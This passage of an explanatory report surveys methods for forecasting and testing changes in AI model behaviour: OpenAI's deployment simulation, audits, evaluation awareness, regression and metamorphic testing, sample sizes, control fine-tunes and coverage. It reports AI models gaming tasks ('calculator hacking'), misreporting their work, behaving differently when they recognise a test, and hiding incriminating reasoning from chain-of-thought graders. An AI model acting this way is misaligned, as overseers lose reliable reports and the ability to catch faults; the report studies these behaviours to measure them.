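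The simulation beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably care most about large changes. But a developer learns which behaviours changed a lot only after release, so it cannot decide beforehand when to rely on the simulation.

For 6 of 9 kinds of content, the simulation was better than rates estimated from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the results.

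OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the models. For a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the rates ran from below 1 to more than 300 in 100,000, so a forecaster who knew only which behaviours were usually common would also get a high correlation.

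To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. This removed any difference in what users were asking, so the remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect copy of the real product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed it, but they do not report a new blind forecast to show how much this helped.

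### Searching for behaviour that nobody listed

Deployment simulation would add most to a trait panel by catching behaviours the panel doesn't list, but the evidence that it can do this comes from one case. Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, and found that it would have exposed the behaviour before release. However, they already knew the behaviour existed when they ran the audit. It was also fairly common, so the case shows little about how well the audit would detect rarer behaviours.

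They also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. From this they calculated how common an undiscovered kind could still be. Suppose the audit detects any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times would be only 0.5%. With ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The researchers conclude that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred as often as once in 35,000 conversations.

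No panel result supports a conclusion like this. The arithmetic is sound, but the assumption about the audit is doubtful. If the auditing software does not recognise a behaviour as wrong, it may miss that behaviour even across ten thousand cases. The audit also looked only for misalignment. At about the same time, users were noticing that GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins more often, but the study does not report this, presumably because a verbal habit does not count as misbehaviour. A hospital might care a great deal about a change in tone that such an audit would ignore.

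### Does the model know that it is being tested?

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and OpenAI researchers say it has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Deployment simulation should give the model fewer clues that it is in a test, because it uses real conversations.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify conversations as tests or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", reasoning about how somebody will oversee or judge the work.

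| Measure | Real use | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that the model labelled as tests | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

All three rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. OpenAI reports that the model labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests. Conventional tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations that the model wrongly labelled as tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

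The comparison somewhat favours the simulation, because the conventional tests were mostly artificial. OpenAI says many of its usual evaluations also draw on real conversations and do not have this problem. In the experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own past conversations, whereas in practice a new model continues an older model's conversations. The experiment therefore does not show whether a new model would notice the older model's style.

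Results from more recent models are harder to interpret. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Graders who rely on that reasoning may therefore miss more misbehaviour, which could explain some of the apparent improvement.

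Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for developers, found higher evaluation awareness in its own tests of Astra. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by Transformer, an AI news publication.

### Models that use tools

Replaying a conversation is simple when the model only has to write an answer, but many models now also edit files, run programs and search the web, sometimes in hundreds of steps. The files and websites will have changed since the original conversation, and if the developer lets an unreleased model work on live systems, the model could cause the damage the test was meant to predict.

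Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the program files from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and guessed which was real. Without these resources, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell the two apart. The sessions came from one company's staff, and realistic tools remove one obvious source of error but do not guarantee accurate forecasts.

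### Rare failures and new uses

OpenAI says the method could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages in these experiments. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen about 50 times in 500 million real ones. To catch such rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, and they still recommend tests by people who try to make the model fail.

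Old conversations also show only how people used the old model. If the new one can do more, its users will soon ask for things that nobody asked before. The simulation covers only one reply at a time, so it cannot capture a user and a model gradually drawing each other into a delusion. The researchers tried simulating several turns but saw no clear benefit.

The sample is also limited to conversations whose users allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all API use, so a law firm that fine-tunes a model for its own work could not assume that the forecasts apply to it. The firm could run its own simulation if it has kept enough past conversations, but a firm introducing its first model has none.

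### Can outsiders run the simulation?

Every result so far comes from OpenAI's study of its own models, which used private conversations that outsiders cannot check. Outsiders can instead replay public conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million that ChatGPT users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three models write new final replies to 100,000 of them. Forecasts from these replies missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

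Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the same rate as in real use, even though the conversations were two to three years old. But for six behaviours closely tied to work with tools, such as misreporting what the model has done, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so the sample bears little resemblance to work with tools.

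Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviours rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for hidden uncertainty roughly tripled, because the judge could no longer check whether the model was uncertain.

A public collection also lets people compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to point out any misaligned behaviour, without giving it a list of behaviours to look for. For the 11 models that also appear in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. Both rankings may reflect general quality more than any specific danger. GPT-5.4 might also favour OpenAI models because it is one itself. A second judge produced nearly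 the same order, but it was another OpenAI model and could have the same preference.

### Who reports, and who sees the data?

Anyone can report a suspected drug side effect to a public authority, and researchers can study the coded reports. People who complain about a chatbot mostly tell the company that makes it, or post on social media. The company can compare complaints with its logs, but it also has a commercial interest in what the comparison shows.

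Users will miss many trait shifts, even if reporting them is easy. Fabricated facts rose from 268 to 322 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Someone who read 1,000 replies from each model would see, on average, 2.7 fabricated facts from the first and 3.2 from the second, and would be no more likely to notice the increase than a doctor was to notice a few extra heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib. Users who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain about it. Hospitals may not know when a supplier has changed a model, as Kellogg and colleagues point out, so their reports could combine two versions under one name.

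A government could set up a reporting system for AI like those for drugs. It would have to decide which events count, who must report them and who may see the reports. If it defines events by the harm done, such as an injury or a financial loss, people can report harm from a trait that nobody has named. A fixed list of faults would produce more consistent reports but would miss new faults. The government could also require developers to report and let users report voluntarily, since developers have the logs and users know what happened afterwards.

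Balendran and colleagues want each medical AI system to come with a table that lists its known faults by seriousness and frequency, like the information sheet for a drug. On the European scale for side effects, fabricated facts in GPT-5.4 would be "uncommon" (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100) and calculator hacking "rare" (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000). Such a table would also let outsiders check a developer's forecasts against what happened.

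After release, developers can search their own traffic without waiting for complaints, much as drug regulators search health records. OpenAI says it now checks for signs of misalignment in all the tool-using work that Astra does for outside users. This monitoring covers only work that passes through OpenAI's own computers.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run and fine-tune the model on their own computers. Nobody has a complete record of how such a model is used. The developer may know how many people downloaded it, but a single download could serve one hobbyist or a million customers. Companies that run the model for others can log their own traffic, but private copies leave no record outside the machines they run on. If somebody finds a dangerous trait, the developer can publish a corrected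 version but cannot withdraw the old one.

A report about a fine-tuned model would have to identify the exact fine-tune and the instructions and software used with it. Two copies with the same name can behave differently, and the person writing the report may not know which one they used. If reports did include this information, the large number of fine-tunes could help, because analysts would have many versions to compare. A developer with three or four models lacks that basis for comparison.

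Testing before release is easier with open weights than with a closed model. Outsiders can give the original model and the fine-tune the same public conversations, read any reasoning the models write, and use methods that need access to the weights, such as Angell and colleagues' technique for estimating rare failures. But public conversations may be nothing like the fine-tune's eventual use, and without logs of that use, nobody can later check whether the forecast from these tests was right.

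## How does regression testing compare an old model with a new one?

Programmers can rarely write down everything a program should do, but they usually have a version that people already use and accept. They keep a suite of regression tests that this version passes. If a test fails after a change, the change has probably broken something.

For the online shop whose new rounding rule broke its refunds, one test might process a return and check that the refund equals what the customer paid. The test passes under the old rule and fails under the new one, so a programmer who was thinking only about the checkout page learns that refunds are broken before any customer does.

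### Choosing which tests to run

A large suite can take hours to run, so programmers try not to run all of it after every change. Suppose the shop has 2,000 tests, and 140 of them use the file that contains the rounding rule. With test selection, programmers run only those 140, because the other tests don't use the changed code and should give the same results as before. Programmers can also start with the tests most likely to fail, or remove tests that duplicate others. *DiffTestGen* (2026), a paper on testing code changes with language models, cites methods of all three kinds, including one that tracks which files each test depends on and one that orders tests by their history.

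Test selection relies on knowing which tests use the changed code, and fine-tuning provides no equivalent. A developer can compare the old and new weights to find every one that changed. But a typical model uses nearly all its weights for every reply, so any of those changes could affect any test. A popular method called LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, but the model uses the extra weights for every reply too. A developer who reran every test that uses a changed or added weight would therefore rerun the whole suite.

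Selecting tests by the subject of the training data can also miss unexpected changes. A developer who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and reran only the coding tests would not have found the model's hostility towards humans.

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) select tests by how the system behaves. They tried this on an AI agent that repairs faults in open-source Python programs, using a standard set of 500 reported faults. Their software analyses the old version's logs, including how the agent moves between steps such as reading files, editing code and running tests. It then groups faults on which the agent behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After a change, engineers run the new version on one to four faults from each group, and the software ranks the groups by how likely the agent is to have got worse at them.

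The groups are a compromise between looking at each new failure, which may be due to chance, and averaging over all 500 faults, which can hide a problem with one kind of fault. The table shows the results of two model changes and two changes to the agent's instructions.

| Change | Faults repaired before | Faults repaired after | Groups with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
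| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| First change of instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of instructions | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The agent repaired 27 more faults with Opus 4.5 than with Sonnet 4.5, but it failed more often in seven groups. That count should be read with caution because Muse and colleagues include any increase in failures, even one extra failure in a group of five. The grouping also makes increases likely, since many groups contained only faults that the old version had repaired, so their results could not improve. If engineers reran the old version unchanged, some groups might look worse by chance, and the number that did would be a useful benchmark for the seven.

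The ranking is better than random order, but it takes many test runs. Muse and colleagues score it by how quickly engineers would find the worsened groups by working down the list. For the change from Sonnet to Opus, the score was 0.60 with four faults from each group, compared with 0.41 for a random order. Four faults from each of 52 groups is 208 runs, or about 42% of the full suite. With one fault per group, the score fell to 0.47.

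### Deciding whether an answer is wrong

The refund test works because everyone knows the right amount. A test oracle is whatever programmers use to decide whether an output is acceptable, and the difficulty of finding a reliable one is called the oracle problem. The problem is severe for traits because nobody has a list of correct answers for how warmly a chatbot should respond to a business plan.

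Code is an easier case because testers can run it. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of code-writing models on 164 algorithm problems and 1,140 tasks closer to everyday programming. Each model answered every task ten times. Unit tests ran each program on set inputs and compared the results with known answers. The study also checked for syntax errors, missing imports and poor style, and timed the programs that worked.

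One pair was CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, and a version fine-tuned on exercises in the programming language Kotlin. When both models wrote Python for the algorithm problems, the fine-tuned version produced incorrect code 1.95 percentage points less often but made syntax errors 12.93 points more often. On the everyday tasks, syntax errors rose by only 0.69 points. DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on the same exercises, produced incorrect code 14.94 points less often on the algorithm problems and made syntax errors 1.04 points more often. The same training data had very different side effects on the two models, and a developer who compared only the rates of incorrect code would have seen an improvement in both.

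Abbassi and colleagues then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the CodeLlama pair. It read each program and its unit tests and decided whether the program was correct. Its verdicts showed incorrect code becoming 3.01 points more common, whereas running the tests had shown it becoming less common. GPT-4o-mini caught only 40% of the faulty programs. It also rejected a correct program because it wrongly concluded that neither "grunt" nor "prune" contains "run".

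A judge that made mistakes at the same rates on both models' code would shrink the measured difference between them but would not reverse it, except by chance. GPT-4o-mini was therefore probably more lenient with one model's code than with the other's. A judge scoring flattery could make the same kind of error if fine-tuning changed a model's style, and there would be no unit tests to reveal it.

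### Using the old version as a reference

Testers can partly avoid the oracle problem by comparing the new model with the old one. They can see whether the amount of praise has changed without knowing how much is right. A model usually words its answer differently each time, so comparing texts word for word is little use, and testers compare large samples instead.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had several models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, including 2,000 reviews from each of five OpenAI models. They measured features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, then compared the models using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often a gap that large would occur by chance if both samples came from the same source. Even simple features could distinguish models.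 A hospital could use such a test to discover that its supplier had changed a model without notice, but the test would not show whether the new model was better or worse.

A difference between the old and new models is not always a fault, since a fine-tune meant to make a model briefer should shorten its answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The drop may not reflect a loss of ability, because correct code also fails to run directly when it has formatting marks around it. Those marks would break a program that ran GPT-4's answers automatically, but a person copying out the code might hardly notice them.

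A comparison can also miss faults that both models share. If the old model already flattered users, a new model that flatters them just as much will pass. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore recommends combining a comparison with explicit rules. In its framework, testers rerun a fixed suite of tests whenever the model, the prompt templates or the documents the system uses change substantially. They look for weaker refusals, new factual errors and other broken rules, and ignore harmless changes in wording.

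### Checking pairs of inputs

Metamorphic testing checks whether a model's answers to two questions are related as they should be, even when testers don't know the right answer to either. To test for flattery, a tester could describe the shop that sells only left-hand gloves as the user's own plan in one prompt and as a stranger's in another. Suppose the old model's praise scores 15 for the user and 12 for the stranger, while the new model's scores 70 and 20. The tester doesn't need to decide how much praise the shop deserves to see that the new model favours the user. However, these prompts would not expose a model that praised every plan equally, and a tester has to suspect flattery to write them.

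Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, used the method to compare versions of text classifiers, which sort text into categories. Their example is a spam filter that catches "Win a free iPhone now" but, after an update, lets through the same message with "smartphone" instead of "iPhone". They applied ten relations to four successive versions of a classifier. The updates were retraining, distillation (training a model to imitate another, usually larger one) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). To separate inconsistency from ordinary error, they counted only examples that both versions classified correctly in the original wording.

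In 81 comparisons, Alteron flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 came from tests with superficial changes, such as extra spaces, different capitalization or typos. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% on a test of how two sentences relate logically. But among the 7,513 examples that both versions classified correctly, the share of answers that stayed the same despite extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%.

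Consistency alone doesn't make a model good, since a classifier that gave every text the same label would pass every test that requires the answer to stay the same. The less accurate original model may have looked consistent partly because it favoured certain labels. Still, Hossain and colleagues' results show that a large gain in accuracy can come with a loss of stability.

### How many replies does a comparison need?

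Small samples make it hard to distinguish a trait shift from chance. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day but failed one the next. They suspected that the supplier had changed the model without notice, but ordinary variation between answers could have caused the same result.

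Testers can calculate in advance how many replies they need. If the old model shows a trait at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂, the number of independent replies required from each model is about:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value of z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a risk of 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. For a rise from 1% to 2%:

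n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

Showing that a trait's rate is below 1% takes 299 replies, all without the trait, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes nearly eight times as many replies from each model. With 300 replies from each, testers would have about a 17% chance of detecting that rise.

Testing more traits also produces more false alarms. If testers check 50 independent traits at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. The Bonferroni correction, which Dima and colleagues use for their text features, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the level for each trait falls to 0.1%. This raises z₁ to 3.29 and the required sample to about 5,000 replies per model for each trait.

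| Change in the rate | Replies per model, one trait | Replies per model and trait, 50 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 610 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 5,000 |
| 10% to 11% | 14,700 | 32,100 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 51,100 |

If each trait needs its own prompts, testing 50 traits with 5,000 replies each takes 250,000 replies per model. Testers can roughly halve this by working in two rounds. They first test every trait at the 5% level with 2,300 replies each, which takes 115,000 replies per model and produces 2.5 false alarms on average. For each flagged trait, they then collect 5,000 fresh replies from each model, test again at the 5% level, and report a change only if the second test finds one in the same direction. The chance of any false alarm is then about 6%, and the chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in any one trait is still about 79%.

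Giving both models the same prompts can also help, because some prompts are more likely than others to draw out a trait. In the best case, the new model fails on every prompt the old one failed on, plus an equal number of others, and about 780 prompts are enough to detect that the failure rate has doubled.

Many panels compare average scores, which usually takes fewer replies. If scores from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 20, detecting a five-point rise with 80% power takes about 250 replies from each model. But averages can hide rare failures. If one reply in 100 scores 100 instead of 15, the average rises by only 0.85 points, and detecting that takes about 8,700 replies from each model.

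### Control fine-tunes and repeated runs

Even a large sample can show only that two models differ, not why. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model on contracts and finds that it flatters people more than the original did. Something in the contracts may encourage flattery, or any fine-tuning of that length may have the same effect. To find out, the firm can train a control fine-tune, which is another copy of the original model trained in the same way on data without the suspected cause. Drug researchers use negative controls for a similar reason.

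Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, found that traits can shift even when the training data carry no intended signal. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, such as misalignment through number sequences. The researchers instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it write number sequences or solutions to maths problems. They removed any outputs that mentioned the animal and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. For control data, they left out the instruction. They then measured how likely each fine-tuned model was to begin its answer with the animal's name when asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

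The control training had almost no effect on average across five small open models and all the animals. But in Qwen2.5-3B, the control training on neutral maths solutions cut the probability of "dog" from 19.9% to 11.0%, while training on solutions from the dog-loving model cut it to 2.1%. About half of the latter drop of nearly 18 points therefore also occurred in the control, but someone who compared the second trained model only with the original would blame the dog-loving data for all of it.

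The choice of control also matters. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on neutral number sequences generated by its original version, the probability of "dog" stayed at about 20%. When it was trained on random numbers, the probability fell to 4.2%. A control should therefore differ from the real training data only in the suspected cause.

During neutral training, the probabilities that started highest also fluctuated most. The correlation between starting probability and fluctuation was 0.83 for maths solutions and 0.87 for number sequences. This is partly arithmetic, because a probability of 0.1% cannot fall by nine points. But it suggests that allowing the same small change, in percentage points, for every trait in a panel could cause many false alarms about the training data.

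Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called a seed fixes these choices, and Yanagisawa and colleagues ran each experiment with three seeds. After training on maths solutions from a model with a preference for eagles, Qwen2.5-3B's probability of "eagle" averaged 5.5%, plus or minus 5.7 percentage points, so a single run might have shown a large effect or almost none.

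The law firm must still test the exact model it plans to release, because extra flattery matters whatever caused it. It needs controls and repeated training runs to decide what to change in the training data, or to predict whether next month's retraining will have the same effect. The precision of those estimates depends on the number of training runs as well as the number of replies. If the true rate of flattery varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points (an invented figure), the average of three runs has a standard error of at least 0.29 points, even with millions of replies from each.

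Most of the evidence in this study concerns animal preferences. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment but could not do so reliably in these models. The study therefore does not show how much honesty or hostility would change under neutral training, but it gives developers a reason to measure such changes before blaming their data.

### How suites grow

When a fault gets past the tests, programmers usually fix it and add a test that would have caught it. The shop would keep its refund test for as long as it gives refunds. The framework for regulated software likewise recommends building a suite from core tasks and past failures.

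This kind of test is more reliable for ordinary software than for a language model. The refund test repeats the calculation that went wrong, but a prompt that once drew out flattery is only one of many that might. If developers later train on that prompt, the model may learn to answer it frankly while still flattering users in reply to other prompts. Testers can write new versions of the prompt and keep them out of the training data, but they then have to run the old model again, because its stored replies were to different prompts.

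As a suite grows, it also takes longer to run, so developers may be tempted to delete tests that have passed for years. Such a test may keep passing because the fault cannot return, or only because nobody has yet made a change that would bring it back.

Even a suite that kept every test would mostly check for faults people have already found or expected. Chishti and colleagues wrote their 25 prompts around failures they anticipated, and they acknowledge having no principled way to show how much of a model's behaviour such a suite covers.

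## What does test coverage measure, and what does it leave out?

Programmers often judge how thorough their tests are by coverage, which is the share of a given set of program parts, such as lines of code, that the tests run. Tools can measure coverage automatically and highlight the lines that no test has run.

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage, or decision coverage, is the share of possible paths out of each decision that the tests take. Suppose the online shop accepts a return only if the customer has a receipt and the item is unopened. Two tests can cover both branches. One tries to return an unopened item with a receipt, which the shop should accept, and the other tries to return an opened item without a receipt, which it should refuse. But if a programmer wrote "or" instead of "and", both tests would still pass.

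Stricter criteria would reveal this mistake. Modified condition coverage requires every combination of conditions, so the return rule needs four tests and a decision with ten conditions needs 1,024. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs fewer because it only requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. For the return rule, three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one with only the receipt and one with only the unopened item. A decision with ten conditions typically needs about 11. The aviation standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software, as Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) note in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*.

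### Full coverage can miss a fault

Consider a function that takes two whole numbers, a and b:

```
if a > 0: return a / b
otherwise: return 0
```

The inputs (1, 1) and (0, 1) run every statement and take both branches. Because the decision has only one condition, they also satisfy the stricter criteria. But the function still fails on (1, 0), where it divides by zero. Full coverage shows that a test ran the division, but not that any test tried a value that makes it fail. A test can also raise coverage without checking the function's output.

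The function needs a check for b = 0, but a coverage tool counts only code that exists, so it cannot list the missing check as untested. Similarly, if the shop's policy is to refuse returns after 30 days but nobody programmed that limit, the tests could run every line without ever trying a late return. Someone has to compare the program with the policy to notice the omission.

### Planting faults in a program

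Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults, as well as whether they run the code. A tool takes a program that passes its tests and makes many copies, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different operator or a deleted statement. The tool then runs the tests on each mutant, and the tests catch the mutant if at least one of them fails. The table shows three mutants of the division function.

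| Change to the function | Result for (1, 1) | Result for (0, 1) | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | |
| a > 0 becomes a < 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| a / b becomes a × b | 1 | 0 | No |
| a > 0 becomes a ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The two tests have full coverage but catch only one of the three mutants. Adding the input (6, 3) catches the mutant that multiplies instead of dividing, because it returns 18 instead of 2. Adding (0, 0) catches the last mutant, which divides zero by zero where the original returns 0. The tests now catch all three mutants, but they still miss the original fault because they don't include (1, 0).

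Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on mutation testing, gives the example of a function that returns a if a < b, and otherwise returns b. Changing < to ≤ makes a difference only when the numbers are equal, and then either one is the right answer. No test can catch such an equivalent mutant, so testers leave it out of the mutation score:

mutation score = mutants caught / mutants that are not equivalent

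No software can recognise every equivalent mutant, so people have to inspect the mutants the tests missed. If they wrongly dismiss one as equivalent, the score will be too high.

Google uses mutation testing without calculating a score, because developers find a score hard to act on. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google's system changes only the code that a developer is working on. It shows the developer at most seven missed mutants per file, and the developer can write a specific test to catch each one. In a dataset of almost 15 million mutants, files whose developers had seen more mutants tended to gain more tests with each change, and their existing tests caught more of the new mutants. Files whose developers saw only coverage results did not show this growth in testing. Projects chose whether to join, so other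 differences between them may explain part of the effect.

### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs. The suites ranged from 3 to 3,000 tests, with 1,000 suites of each size. They measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it caught. When they ignored suite size, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.79 to 0.95. But larger suites tend to cover more code and catch more mutants.

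Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was generally low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage added little information, because suites that ranked high on one kind ranked high on the others too. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage can reveal untested code, but high coverage does not show that tests are effective. Their suites rarely reached very high coverage, so the study could have missed a stronger relationship there. They also assumed that mutants missed by a program's full set of tests were equivalent to the original program, which excluded up to 35% of a program's mutants.

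*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, seems to contradict them, but the two studies addressed different questions. This paper compared the existing test suites of many open-source programs and found that, of several kinds of coverage, statement coverage best predicted how many mutants a suite caught. A program with 90% coverage may well have better tests than another program with 30%, even if coverage is a poor way to choose between two suites of 100 tests for the same program.

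In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) argue against controlling for suite size by drawing suites at random. Developers write tests to exercise particular behaviour, and the number of tests follows from that. Because size and coverage rise together, holding size fixed also removes much of the variation in coverage that researchers need to measure its effect.

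Chen and colleagues made a more realistic comparison using 231 real faults. They chose tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it increased coverage. The resulting suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. Choosing tests that caught more mutants also worked better than random choice. Coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants until the tests had covered everything they could. After that, mutants still helped identify useful tests.

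But when the researchers reduced a suite that detected a fault to a smaller one with the same coverage, the smaller suite often missed the fault. When they reduced the suite so that it still caught the same mutants, most of the smaller suites did detect the fault. Coverage can therefore help a developer choose the next test, but two suites with the same coverage can differ greatly in the faults they find.

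### Do planted faults predict real ones?

Mutation testing is useful only if tests that catch mutants also tend to catch real faults. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the tests that existed before its discovery with the same tests plus one that exposed it. For 73% of the faults, the added test also caught mutants that the earlier tests had missed.

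Some of those extra tests caught more mutants because they ran more code. Of the 258 tests that did not increase statement coverage, 59% caught at least one new mutant. This figure is more relevant to a developer whose tests already have high coverage.

Just and colleagues investigated the other 95 faults. In 32 cases, a better choice of mutants could have helped. For example, one program searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last, and few tools create mutants by replacing one library function with a similar one. In the remaining 63 cases, no obvious kind of mutant would have helped.

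Petrović and colleagues found a similar result in 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. For 70% of them, the tests in use before the fix missed a mutant that the tests added with the fix caught. The researchers examined 50 of the other bugs and found no suitable kind of mutant for 23. They conclude that mutation testing can help show whether programmers have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one. The 70% figure doesn't measure how many bugs mutation testing would have prevented, because a developer shown the missed mutant might have written a test that caught the mutant but not the bug.

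Andrews (2005) found that mutants made by a tool resembled real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Testing a suite against handmade faults could therefore underestimate how well it detects real ones.

### Coverage for neural networks

A language model runs much the same code for every prompt, so a few test prompts can cover most of it. Researchers have proposed neuron coverage as an alternative. A neuron is a small unit of the network that combines several numbers into one, called its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen level for at least one test input.

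Critics object that this percentage depends on the chosen level, and that a neuron exceeding that level has no clear connection to good or bad behaviour. A neuron may contribute to answers on many subjects, and a flattering answer and a frank one may use mostly the same neurons to different degrees. A varied set of mathematics problems might activate nearly every neuron without testing whether the model flatters users. Like statement coverage, neuron coverage also does not measure whether the outputs were acceptable.

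### A percentage of which traits?

A developer can't calculate what share of all traits a panel covers, because there is no agreed complete list of traits. Hunter and colleagues tested 24 traits and Domingues and colleagues tested eight behaviours, but neither number is a share of a known total. Branch coverage can be calculated for the division function because any programmer would count exactly two branches.

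The percentage also depends on how a developer divides up the traits. Suppose a panel tests 20 of the 25 traits on the developer's list, or 80%. If the developer splits one of the untested traits into six narrower ones, the same panel covers 20 of 30, or 67%. If the developer instead splits dishonesty into six kinds, all of which the panel already tests, it covers 25 of 30, or 83%. A developer can also claim 100% by listing only the traits the panel tests.

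A coverage percentage can still be useful if the list of things to test comes from a separate source, such as a specification. Before the GPT-4o update, checking OpenAI's tests against each rule in its Model Spec would have revealed that there was no test for sycophancy, just as comparing the shop's program with its returns policy would reveal the missing 30-day limit. This check would not have revealed a gap in the Model Spec itself.

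Even if a trait is on the list, the panel's prompts may not bring it out, just as the input (1, 1) covers the division without revealing the fault.

### Planting trait shifts

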